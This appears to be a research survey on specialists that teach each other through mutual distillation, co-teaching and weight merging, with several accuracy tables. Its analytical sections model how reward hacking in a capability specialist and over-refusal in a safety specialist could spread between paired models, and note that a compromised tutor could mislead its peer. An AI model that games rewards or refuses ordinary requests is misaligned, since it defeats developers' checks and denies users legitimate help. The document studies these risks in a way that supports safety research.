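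*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was correct on 98.4 per cent, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from different companies sometimes make the same errors with confidence. Its evidence is weaker because it comes from only 46 science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong.

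Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, only 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and the models choose the same wrong option on 87 per cent of those questions, 11 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong.

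Specialists trained from the same checkpoint probably share many of its errors. Mutual imitation can do little about these, because it doesn't change either model where both already give the same probabilities. The specialists are more likely to differ in faults they acquired separately, such as over-refusal in one and reward hacking in the other. Imitation can change these faults, but it may spread rather than correct them.

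### Peers that also have the correct answers

Mutual imitation is safer when the learners also train on correct labels. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of networks to sort photographs into 100 categories. Network 1's loss was its ordinary error on the labels plus KL(p₂ ‖ p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for the categories. Network 2's loss was its own error on the labels plus KL(p₁ ‖ p₂). The table gives accuracy on new photographs.

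| Pair | Each trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 and ResNet-32 | 69.0% and 69.0% | 71.2% and 70.8% |
| Wide ResNet and ResNet-32 | 78.7% and 69.0% | 79.0% and 70.7% |
| Wide ResNet and Wide ResNet | 78.7% and 78.7% | 80.3% and 80.1% |

The Wide ResNet is about 70 times larger than ResNet-32, but even it gained slightly from the weaker network.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the networks did not drift into "groupthink" because the labels soon taught both of them the right category for every training photograph. After that, the networks differed mainly in which other categories they ranked as likely. One might rank oak second for a photograph of a maple, while the other ranks willow second. By imitating each other, the networks learned to spread their probability over more of these alternatives, which probably helped them with unfamiliar photographs.

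In these experiments, mutual learning also did better than one-way distillation. ResNet-32's accuracy rose to 70.7 per cent when it learned together with a Wide ResNet, but only to 69.5 per cent when the Wide ResNet was a frozen teacher. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, repeated the comparison and found that the difference came from the choice of teacher. They got 69.5 per cent with a teacher that had almost memorised its training photographs, but 70.7 per cent with another checkpoint of the same teacher. They expect co-distillation to produce only slightly better models than well-tuned one-way distillation.

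In experiments by Anil and colleagues, the main advantage of mutual distillation was speed. They trained two copies of a language model on different parts of a large collection of web text. The copies first trained separately so that they would not become alike too soon. Each then also trained to match the predictions of a saved version of the other, which could be 50 or more steps out of date. The pair reached the best error of an ordinary model in half as many steps. When both copies trained on the same text, however, they did only slightly better than the ordinary model. Most of the benefit came from what each copy had learned from text that the other had not seen.

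Anil and colleagues also measured how much a model's predictions change when it is trained again from scratch. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the predictions of two such runs differed on average by 0.029 with ordinary training and by 0.019 with co-distillation, about a third less. The prediction error fell only from 0.4480 to 0.4458, which is within the variation between runs.

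### Peers with faulty labels

In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on data in which they had replaced up to half of the labels with wrong ones. In every batch, each network selects its low-loss examples, and the other network trains on them. Early in training, these examples mostly have correct labels, because networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions. The networks share only their choice of examples and do not imitate each other's probabilities.

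The table compares co-teaching with ordinary training and with MentorNet, a method in which one network selects its own training examples. In the rows marked "paired", all the mislabeled examples in a category have the same wrong label. In the row marked "random", their labels are spread over all the other categories.

| Data and wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
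|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 45% paired | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| Photographs in 10 categories, 45% paired | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| Photographs in 10 categories, 50% random | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Photographs in 100 categories, 45% paired | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

Han and colleagues argue that the second network helps because the two networks make different selection errors. If a network selects its own training examples, a mislabeled example has a low loss once the network has started to fit it, so the network selects it again and fits it more closely. In co-teaching, the example goes to a peer that may not have made the same mistake.

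Decoupling, which trains only on examples that the two networks classify differently, reached 48.8 per cent accuracy on the ten-category photographs with paired errors, no better than ordinary training. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one, and many of the examples they disagreed on had wrong labels.

Co-teaching works only if correct labels are more common than any particular wrong one. If more than half of the maples were labeled "oak", "oak" would be the consistent pattern, and the networks would discard the correct labels as exceptions. Reward hacking could be similar. If a faulty test always rewards the same trick, the trick is the consistent pattern, and a peer trained on the same test would probably accept it too.

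### Two policies with one reward

*Dual Policy Distillation* (Lai, Zha and colleagues, 2020) applies mutual imitation to reinforcement learning by training two policies on the same task with the same reward but different random starting weights. Each policy takes a step to increase its reward and then a step to imitate the other.

The method tries to make each policy imitate the other only where the other is better. Let V(s) be a policy's expected total future reward from state s. Lai and colleagues prove that a hybrid that follows whichever policy has the higher V in each state is at least as good as both policies in every state. If each policy is better in some states, the hybrid is better than either. In practice, V is an estimate, and choosing the teacher strictly by this estimate picked the wrong teacher in many states. Lai and colleagues therefore weight the imitation loss by exp(α(V_peer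 − V_own)), so that a policy imitates its peer more strongly where the peer appears to have a larger advantage. The constant α reflects how far the estimates can be trusted.

They tested the method on four simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. With PPO, a standard algorithm, mean returns were 1.6 to 4.4 per cent higher than those of a single policy trained for twice as many steps. These gains are smaller than the reported spread between runs. The best returns in each run improved more, by 9 to 58 per cent, although the largest gain was on a task where the single policy's results varied greatly.

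The two policies became much more alike than independently trained ones. In the walking task with another algorithm, DDPG, the average distance between their actions fell from 0.43 to 0.30 during training, compared with a fall from 2.59 to 2.30 for two separate DDPG policies. In *Online Policy Distillation with Decision-Attention*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained three policies together on Atari games and found that simple averaging made them alike too quickly. To address this, they gave each policy its own weights for its peers.

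When two policies share a reward, comparing their value estimates (V) can show which should teach in each state. This comparison doesn't work for a safety specialist and a capability specialist, because V means expected safety for one and expected task success for the other. A high V for the capability specialist might even come from reward hacking.

### Two policies with different rewards

A short, idealised mathematical derivation shows where two policies with different rewards end up. It assumes that both train on the same prompts, each finds its exact optimum before the other updates, and both have the same penalty β for differing from each other.

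Let r₁ be the safety reward and r₂ the capability reward. The safety specialist π₁ maximises its average r₁ minus β KL(π₁ ‖ π₂). With π₂ held fixed, the best policy is

π₁ ∝ π₂ exp(r₁ / β).

The capability specialist then does the same with its own reward:

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r₂ / β).

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that each full round multiplies the capability specialist's old probabilities by exp((r₁ + r₂) / β), before rescaling them to sum to one. If both specialists start from π₀, then after n rounds

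π₂ ∝ π₀ exp(n(r₁ + r₂) / β).

The two specialists move towards whichever reply has the highest sum of their two rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the penalty usually keeps the policy close to a frozen checkpoint. Here, the penalty keeps each specialist close to the other, which is also moving, so it never stops the pair from moving further together.

Suppose β is 1, and a prompt has three possible replies that each specialist initially gives with equal probability. The last three columns show the capability specialist's probabilities.

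| Reply | Safety reward | Capability reward | Sum | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Neither specialist would make the safe answer its most likely output if trained only on its own reward, but imitating each other leads them to do so. The safety specialist still leans towards refusal for a while. In the third round, it assigns a probability of 0.67 to the safe answer, 0.24 to the refusal and 0.09 to the harmful answer. If each specialist had instead trained once with the same penalty towards the frozen starting checkpoint, and a new student had then matched their normalised geometric mean, that student would give the safe answer with a probability of only 0.40.

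As with adding the rewards, the pair also misses compromises that do not have the highest sum. If the safe answer earned only 0.4 from each reward, for a sum of 0.8, both specialists would eventually abandon it. The capability specialist would end each round refusing half the time and giving the harmful answer the other half. The safety specialist would then shift to refusing 73 per cent of the time, and the capability specialist would shift back to half.

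The starting probabilities also matter. A reply that starts at zero stays there, because each round only multiplies the existing probabilities. If the safe answer in the table started at 0.001 and the other two replies shared the rest equally, it would take 11 rounds to become the most likely reply.

### When the other objective can outvote a hack

A fourth reply could exploit a flaw in the capability reward. Suppose it earns 2 for capability and 0 for safety, because it is useless but not dangerous. Its total of 2 is higher than the safe answer's 1.6. If all four replies start with equal probability, the fourth reply has a probability of about 0.71 after three rounds, and the safe answer has 0.22. Both specialists eventually choose the fourth reply every time, although it earns the safety specialist nothing.

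The safe answer becomes more likely than the hack only if the safety reward for the hack is below −0.4, which brings the hack's total reward below 1.6. At exactly −0.4, the two stay equally likely. At −1, after three rounds, the safe answer has a probability of 0.67 and the hack 0.11. The safety specialist therefore has to penalise the hack by more than the hack's advantage in capability, and a neutral score is not enough. A specialist trained to recognise dangerous content may not penalise a program that cheats its tests.

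Giving the specialists different penalties can help. With penalties β₁ and β₂, the pair maximises r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, so raising a specialist's penalty reduces the influence of its reward. In this example, the safe answer wins if β₂ is between 1.5 and 4 times β₁. The hack wins below that range, and refusal wins above it. To choose a suitable value, the developer would need to know roughly how much reward the hack gets.

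Early tests could also miss a rare hack. If the hack starts with a probability of 0.001, the other three replies share the rest equally, and both penalties are 1, then after five rounds the capability specialist gives the safe answer with a probability of 0.89 and the hack with a probability of 0.02. The pair would appear to be improving steadily, but after 20 rounds the hack would have a probability of 0.90.

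The drift stops if each specialist also has a penalty for moving away from the frozen starting checkpoint. With this penalty and the mutual one both set to 1, the specialists settle at

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(⅔r₁ + ⅓r₂) and π₂ ∝ π₀ exp(⅓r₁ + ⅔r₂).

Each specialist then gives its own reward twice as much weight as the other's. If the four replies start out equally likely and the hack again earns 0 for safety, the capability specialist gives the hack with probability 0.41 and the safety specialist with probability 0.26. If the safety specialist were penalized only for moving away from the checkpoint, it would give the hack with probability 0.14. The frozen checkpoint limits how far the fault spreads but does not stop it from reaching the safety specialist.

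### When each specialist teaches only on its own prompts

So far, both rewards have applied to every prompt. In practice, a developer is more likely to let each specialist teach only on the kind of prompt its reward is designed for. This removes the check that the other reward provided.

Suppose the prompt with four replies belongs to the capability specialist alone. The safety specialist receives no reward on it and copies the capability specialist, so π₁ = π₂. If the capability specialist then improves its reward under the same penalty as before, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r₂ / β). With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the hack's probability reaches 0.93 after three rounds. The safety reward no longer appears in the formula, so the result doesn't depend on how much the safety specialist would have penalised the hack. The penalty for differing from the safety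 specialist doesn't prevent the hack either, because by then the safety specialist has copied it.

The reverse happens if the prompt belongs to the safety specialist alone. After three rounds, the probability of refusal is 0.61 and that of the safe answer is 0.33. With more rounds, both models eventually refuse every time. The capability specialist learns to over-refuse even though its reward for refusing is zero.

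This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on harmful requests might make the safety specialist resist a hack in a coding task, or a hack learned in coding might carry over to other requests. The formulas can't be used to predict which effect would be stronger. The developer could restore a direct check by scoring some of the same prompts with both rewards, but this would work only if the safety reward penalised the hack.

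## Language-model specialists that teach each other during training

In April 2026, Gu and colleagues applied mutual imitation to language-model specialists with Co-Evolving Policy Distillation (CoPD). Each specialist teaches only on its own kind of prompt, so the reward used to train the other doesn't directly test what it teaches. All the specialists were trained to give correct answers, and Gu and colleagues measured only accuracy. Their results can show whether two-way teaching passes on competence better than one-way teaching, but evidence on safety has to come from other work.

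### How CoPD alternates practice and teaching

CoPD starts with identical copies of one model, called branches. Each branch has its own prompts and its own reward. In the main experiment, one branch worked on mathematics problems in text and the other on problems that include an image. Training repeats a cycle with two phases:

1. Each branch trains with GRPO on its own prompts, and the branches drift apart.
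2. Each branch continues GRPO on its own prompts and also answers prompts from the other branch's set. The other branch scores every token of those answers, and both kinds of training go into the same update.

When branch k answers one of branch j's prompts, the score for each token y is

β_k [log π_j(y) − log π_k(y)],

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. This is the usual sampled-token signal of on-policy distillation, multiplied by a constant β_k that controls how much branch k learns from its peer compared with its own reward. Meanwhile, branch j is learning from branch k in the same way. After the last cycle, the developer merges the branches' weights into one model.

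With three specialists, Gu and colleagues use the text branch as a hub. It trains by mutual distillation with an image branch and a video branch, which never teach each other directly. They chose text as the hub because image and video reasoning both depend on the underlying language model. A hub also reduces the number of pairs that must teach each other as specialists are added, with ten specialists needing 9 pairs instead of 45. But a fault in the image branch could spread through the hub to the video branch if it also affects how the hub handles text prompts.

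Continuous teaching can also spread a fault before the developer can find it, because a branch in CoPD starts teaching long before its training ends. The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that frozen specialists can be evaluated one at a time before any other model learns from them.

### The case for teaching early

Gu and colleagues argue that specialists trained to completion before distillation have drifted too far apart to learn much from each other. To test this, they used one image specialist as the teacher and created a series of students, each trained briefly at a different sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's text is). They measured the overlap between each student's ten most likely tokens and the teacher's, then gave every student the same amount of distillation. Students with more overlap gained more on WeMath, a test of mathematics problems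 with diagrams (correlation 0.89).

As the specialists trained separately with reinforcement learning, their overlap with the starting model fell steadily, and a measure combining both directions of the KL divergence rose about tenfold.

The correlation comes from one teacher and one test, WeMath, which is also the image test on which the specialist had improved most, from 52.38 to 59.14. Training at different temperatures may have changed the students in ways other than overlap. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' work on uncertainty, students tended to gain more from teachers with less overlap, although that correlation was uncertain. Gu and colleagues expect the gain to disappear as overlap approaches 100 per cent, because identical models cannot learn from each other, but none of their students came close to that level.

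### CoPD against distillation after training

The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and video as input. The table gives average accuracy on seven image tests and five text tests.

| Model | Image | Text | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.00 | 55.78 | 54.74 |
| Image specialist | 55.76 | 55.51 | 55.65 |
| Text specialist | 54.88 | 57.89 | 56.13 |
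| One model trained on both sets of prompts | 55.69 | 55.48 | 55.60 |
| Text specialist, then taught by image specialist | 55.99 | 56.23 | 56.09 |
| Image specialist, then taught by text specialist | 56.44 | 56.09 | 56.29 |
| CoPD | 56.97 | 58.76 | 57.71 |

CoPD leads the two models that learned from a finished specialist by 1.4 to 1.6 points. It scored higher than each of them on nine of the twelve tests, so the lead does not come from a chance result on one test. But Gu and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. For comparison, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which merging, mixed training and multi-teacher distillation gave averages within 1.4 points of one another, while scores on single tests differed by up to 8.6 points.

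CoPD's lead over the specialists is less secure. Much of its advantage over the text specialist comes from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition on which CoPD scored 30.83 and the text specialist 27.50. A specialist trained only on video also scored 30.83. All reported HMMT scores are multiples of 1/120, which would fit 30 problems attempted four times each, so CoPD and the text specialist may differ by only four correct answers. Without HMMT, CoPD's lead over the text specialist on text tests falls from 0.87 to 0.26 points, while its lead over the better of the two distilled models remains about 1.9 points.

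The experiment with three specialists gave a similar result.

| Model | Image | Text | Video | All 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all prompts | 56.17 | 55.39 | 59.62 | 56.79 |
| Frozen specialists teaching one student (MOPD) | 56.37 | 56.80 | 58.32 | 56.99 |
| CoPD | 57.12 | 58.63 | 59.21 | 58.12 |

CoPD scored higher than MOPD on twelve of the sixteen tests and tied on one, but mixed training did better on video. CoPD's video average was higher than the video specialist's 58.75 only because of one test of mathematics in videos. On the other three video tests, the specialist averaged 61.4 and CoPD 60.4.

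### Where the gain comes from

Gu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of distillation after training to students learning too little from their teachers. This is consistent with the image specialist's text score, which rose from 55.51 to 56.09 when the text specialist taught it, only a quarter of the way to the teacher's score. But it doesn't explain the text specialist's results, because that model learned from the image specialist and lost some of its own skill. Its image score rose from 54.88 to 55.99, slightly above the teacher's 55.76, while its text score fell from 57.89 to 56.23. CoPD guards against such forgetting because each branch keeps training on its own prompts while it learns from the other. Gu and colleagues don't describe any such continued training for the models distilled after training, and adding it might have closed part of the gap with CoPD.

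They also removed parts of CoPD one at a time.

| Version of CoPD | Image | Text | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.97 | 58.76 | 57.71 |
| Only the text branch teaches | 56.78 | 57.41 | 57.04 |
| Only the image branch teaches | 56.48 | 57.78 | 57.02 |
| Text branch alone, without merging | 56.26 | 58.61 | 57.24 |
| Image branch alone, without merging | 56.78 | 57.17 | 56.94 |

One-way teaching during training did better than one-way teaching afterwards, and teaching in both directions added about 0.7 points more. Merging raised the score of a single branch by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The models taught after training were not merged, and Gu and colleagues do not report a score for merging the two separately trained specialists. The benefit of mutual teaching alone is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure.

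Oddly, stopping the image branch from teaching lowered the text average by 1.35 points and the image average by only 0.19, even though that branch teaches only on image problems. Practice on image problems may help with text, or scores may vary by more than a point between runs.

The branches stayed close, as intended. Their overlap fell in each phase of separate practice and recovered in each phase of teaching, but it never dropped below 0.90. The best schedule that Gu and colleagues tried had 1.5 steps of separate practice for every step of mutual teaching. All the schedules they tried did better than distillation after training.

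Merging the specialists' weights into the student is a possible alternative to closer contact during training. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) also found in *No Pain, More Gain* that a student of several frozen teachers can fail to recover some of their abilities, and that its starting weights strongly affect the outcome. They start the student from an equal merge of the specialists and, during distillation, add more of the weight changes of any specialist whose abilities the student is slow to recover. Across five domains, this recovered more of the teachers' performance than starting from the equal merge alone or from supervised fine-tuning.

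The CoPD scores also give a little evidence on whether weaknesses spread between specialists. Separate training on image problems had lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 58.96 to 55.83, and on HMMT from 25.83 to 21.67. The CoPD text branch, which learned from an image branch throughout training, scored 62.08 on AIME and 30.83 on HMMT, higher than the separately trained text specialist on both. It shows no sign of the image specialist's weakness, as we would expect if the image branch teaches only on image problems. But these two tests are noisy, and forgetting some mathematics is different from learning a bad habit such as reward hacking, which a specialist would display on the same prompts it teaches.

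### Specialists that comment on each other's work

Specialists can also teach each other through written comments. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-8B on chemistry, physics and materials science, then trained them in pairs on questions from both subjects. One model answers a question eight times, and its peer writes a short comment on each answer without revealing the solution. A copy of the first model then receives the comment, along with one of the first model's correct answers if it produced any. The first model receives neither and learns to match the copy's probabilities. After a set number of steps, the two models swap roles. The peer's probabilities never enter the loss, so it influences the first model only through its comments.

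The table compares this method with the same self-distillation without a peer.

| Student (peer) | Own subject: before | Without peer | With peer | Other subject: before | Without peer | With peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (physics) | 65.1 | 62.2 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Physics (materials) | 51.6 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| Chemistry (materials) | 56.3 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
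| Materials (chemistry) | 65.1 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| Physics (chemistry) | 51.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 37.3 | 56.7 | 58.9 |
| Chemistry (physics) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

All six students improved in both subjects with a peer, whereas three got worse in their own subject without one. All six also improved in both subjects when trained alone with GRPO, though by less than with a peer.

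Byeon and colleagues counted how often a tutor's comment turned a correct answer into a wrong one. To identify unreliable tutors, they calculated each model's relative shortfall from the better of the two models in each subject and added up the shortfalls. Tutors with a total above 0.2 made correct answers wrong 2.4 times as often as the others. On the easiest questions, the rate was 4.75 per cent for these tutors and 1.13 per cent for the others. On the hardest, the rates were 21.88 and 13.79 per cent. The method therefore stops any tutor above the threshold from commenting until its next evaluation.

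This rule may have made much of the tutoring one-way. In the physics and chemistry pair, the physics student's shortfall on the reported test scores was 0.34 before training and 0.24 afterwards. The materials student paired with chemistry had almost the same figures. On these scores, neither student would have taught its partner at those two points. However, the method uses separate validation questions, and it may have let both students teach in between.

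The rule would also prevent both models from commenting in many pairs with complementary strengths. Byeon and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 100 in one subject and 70 in another, paired with a model that has the opposite scores. Each has a shortfall of 0.3, so neither may comment. A safety specialist and a capability specialist could easily have scores like these.

Byeon and colleagues tried letting each specialist in the physics and chemistry pair comment only in its stronger subject, but the physics student ended up worse at physics than before training. Letting both models comment on everything worked better, and blocking comments from unreliable tutors worked best. Even in their stronger subject, unreliable tutors spoiled correct answers 1.4 times as often as reliable ones, so being good at a subject evidently does not guarantee useful comments on another model's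 mistakes in it. They also warn that a compromised model could feed its peer misleading comments, which the peer would then learn from.

### The missing experiment with safety

Several other methods involve some form of exchange, all between models trained for competence. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) trains a large and a small model together on the same prompts. The large model begins an answer and the small one completes it, with a reward that depends partly on the large model's probabilities. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) lets different models share answers and rewards while each trains on its own objective. It compares sharing at three levels and finds that sharing successful outcomes gives the best balance between stability and learning something new. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) uses a single mixture-of-experts model as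 both learners, running it with more or fewer experts active. The larger configuration improves through reinforcement learning and then teaches the smaller one.

Robotics research pairs safety with competence, but the imitation goes only one way, as with the safe agent and its baseline in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In *Safe CoR* (2024), an agent learns from demonstrations by two experts, but neither expert learns from the agent. One expert pursues reward and may break safety limits, while the other keeps to the limits but may earn little reward. The agent imitates the safe expert more when it is struggling to stay within the limits, and the reward-seeking expert more when it is not.

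As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a two-way exchange between language models in which either model trains for safety. Nobody seems to have independently replicated CoPD either.

### Refreshing a safety teacher

The closest evidence on repeated exchange comes from *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which a safety teacher periodically takes on its student's weights. The method starts with the kind of self-distillation used in OPSA, where the teacher is a copy of the student given a hint that the student does not see. For a harmful request, the hint is to refuse, and for a harmless one, it is to answer fully.

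Normally the teacher's weights stay frozen. In one test with Qwen3-1.7B, Liu and colleagues instead replaced them with the student's current weights every 100 steps. Their other runs lasted 200 steps, and if this one did too, the student learned from an updated teacher only in the last 100. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, its average score on four tests of mathematics, science and coding, and the percentage of harmless prompts it failed to answer fully.

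| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety | Reasoning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 54.41 | 62.79 | 0.20 |
| Frozen teacher | 83.48 | 60.49 | 6.80 |
| Teacher refreshed every 100 steps | 91.61 | 55.44 | not reported |
| Frozen teacher with EOPSA's restrictions | 91.15 | 61.73 | 6.20 |

Refreshing the teacher improved safety by another 8 points but more than tripled the loss in reasoning, from 2.3 points to 7.35. Coding scores fell the most, from 84.55 to 76.22 on HumanEval and from 31.12 to 25.90 on LiveCodeBench. Liu and colleagues do not give the spread for the refreshed version. For the frozen teacher, the standard deviation over three evaluations was about two points or less on every test, so random variation between evaluations is unlikely to explain the drops in coding.

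A simple calculation shows why refreshing the teacher might have this effect. Suppose the hint multiplies the odds of refusing a harmful request by four. A student that starts out refusing half the time will refuse 80 per cent of the time once it has learned to match its teacher. If the teacher then takes on the student's weights and gets the same hint again, it will refuse 94 per cent of the time, which gives the student a stricter target. Nothing in the training keeps the pair close to where it started, as is also the case for two specialists that are penalised only for differing from each other.

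A refreshed teacher would also repeat any other changes the hint causes. Liu and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the divergence between student and teacher. Of those tokens, 71 per cent had nothing to do with safety and reflected differences such as wording or punctuation. Adding these differences a second time could be what damaged reasoning. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* reports a similar side effect in models that read images, which lost more on reasoning-heavy tests than on standard questions about pictures.

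EOPSA's restrictions are meant to avoid this. The method trains only on tokens that matter for safety, such as those where a response switches from complying to refusing, which cuts the number of training tokens per example from about 650 to 7. It also limits the length of the student's responses. With a frozen teacher, these restrictions produced nearly the same safety as refreshing did, but lowered the reasoning score by about one point. Liu and colleagues did not test the restrictions with a refreshed teacher, so it isn't known whether they would prevent the damage.

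In a real exchange between specialists, unlike in this experiment, the capability specialist would keep practising mathematics and coding, as the branches in CoPD do, which might prevent much of the loss in reasoning. But the safety specialist would also be learning from a model with faults of its own, whereas Liu and colleagues' teacher learned only from a student that it had itself been making safer. The experiment also lacks an over-refusal score, which would be important because repeated hints to refuse harmful requests could make a model refuse harmless ones, while repeated hints to answer harmless requests could make it answer harmful ones.

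Liu and colleagues also tested whether a safety teacher could steer a response back to safety by taking over after the student had begun answering a harmful request. Early in training, the teacher succeeded less often when the student had written more, even though it had been given a hint to refuse. A safety specialist that scores a capability specialist's harmful answers may have the same difficulty. When Liu and colleagues trained on every token, a fixed limit of 512 tokens per response gave an average safety score of 85.06, compared with 82.83 for a limit of 1,024. Starting with a short limit and raising it as the teacher got better at steering responses back to safety gave 86.11.

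CoPD's overlap measure is a poor guide to whether two specialists agree about safety, because only a small share of tokens matter for safety. Two models could share more than 90 per cent of their likely tokens on average and still disagree every time about whether to refuse. A developer would need to compare them separately on the tokens where a response begins to comply or refuse.

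## Merging weights and routing between experts instead of imitating

CoPD ends by merging its two branches into one model. A developer can also merge specialists without first training them to imitate each other. *Weight merging* calculates a new model directly from the specialists' weights, without prompts, teachers or further training. A developer can instead keep the specialists' weights side by side in one network and use a small component, the router, to choose between them.

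### Adding up weight changes

If θ₀ is the starting checkpoint and θ_k is specialist k, the difference τ_k = θ_k − θ₀ is called the specialist's *task vector*. The simplest merges add these differences back to the checkpoint:

θ_merge = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K).

Setting α = 1/K averages the specialists' weights. Other values of α give *task arithmetic*. With two specialists, averaging is the same as task arithmetic with α = 0.5 (*Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

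Suppose a network has only two weights, set to (1.0, 2.0) in the checkpoint. Safety training moves them to (1.0, 3.0) and capability training to (1.6, 1.6), so the task vectors are (0, 1.0) and (0.6, −0.4). The average is (1.3, 2.3), which keeps only half of the capability specialist's change to the first weight. Task arithmetic with α = 1 gives (1.6, 2.6) and keeps that change in full. But the specialists moved the second weight in opposite directions, so the merge keeps only 0.6 of the safety specialist's 1.0 increase. The TIES method handles such conflicts by discarding small changes and then keeping only those with the dominant sign. Here it would keep the +1.0 and drop the −0.4. Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

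Merging works only if each weight has the same role in every specialist. Suppose a network has two units, each of which multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights (2, −1), it returns 2 for an input of 1, and 1 for an input of −1. With weights (−1, 2), it returns the same values, because the units have only swapped places. But the average of the two networks has weights (0.5, 0.5), and returns 1 for an input of 1, and 0 for an input of −1. Networks trained from different random weights can differ in this way throughout. Specialists trained from the same checkpoint usually keep each unit in the same role, at least if training does not change their weights too much.

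Imitation doesn't need matching weights, but it also benefits when the teacher and student start from the same checkpoint. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model that did not start from the student's checkpoint. The student's initial KL divergence from this teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from the specialist. With the sampled-token loss, the student's average on two mathematics competitions fell from 50.0 to 48.6 per cent, whereas the specialist had raised it to 58.4. With a top-k loss, training collapsed and the student scored below 1 per cent.

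For the linear learners that Hara and Yamada studied, mutual imitation with equal step sizes leads to exactly the average of the two sets of weights. In a deep network, averaging the weights does not average the outputs, so a developer has to test a merged model to find out what it does.

### The methods compared

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of combining specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering, all trained from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B checkpoint. In the table, 0 is the checkpoint's score and 100 is the specialist's. Ma and colleagues report the averages, and the figures for each domain are calculated from their published scores.

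| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen specialists teaching one student (MOPD) | 91 | 95 | 95 | 93.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 72 | 100 | 84 | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 77.5 |
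| Averaging weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 32.8 |

Averaging three specialists keeps a third of each one's weight change, and in these tests it kept about a third of their gains. Task arithmetic did far better, but Ma and colleagues warn that its results depend heavily on the coefficients. MOPD's lead over the next best methods is less certain than its lead over averaging. On the software test, which Ma and colleagues ran once, that lead was eight solved tasks out of 500.

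In a second round, they retrained the mathematics and instruction specialists starting from the finished student, then distilled them into the student again, which raised the average from 93.7 to 98.6. This is a slow form of two-way exchange, since the specialists also start from the student's weights. They would inherit any fault the student had absorbed in the first round, but the tests measured only task performance.

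In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between the methods. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and tool use from two Qwen3 models, and merged them by task arithmetic with α = 0.6. The table shows results for two of their eight tests, AIME 2026 (mathematics) and IFBench (instruction-following), and the average of all eight.

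| Method | 4B: AIME | 4B: IFBench | 4B: average | 8B: AIME | 8B: IFBench | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Specialist for each test | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
| Merge | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| MOPD | 57.5 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 53.2 |

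Although the averages were similar, merging and mixed training both did better than the mathematics specialist at mathematics and much worse than the instruction specialist at following instructions. MOPD performed close to the matching specialist on each task.

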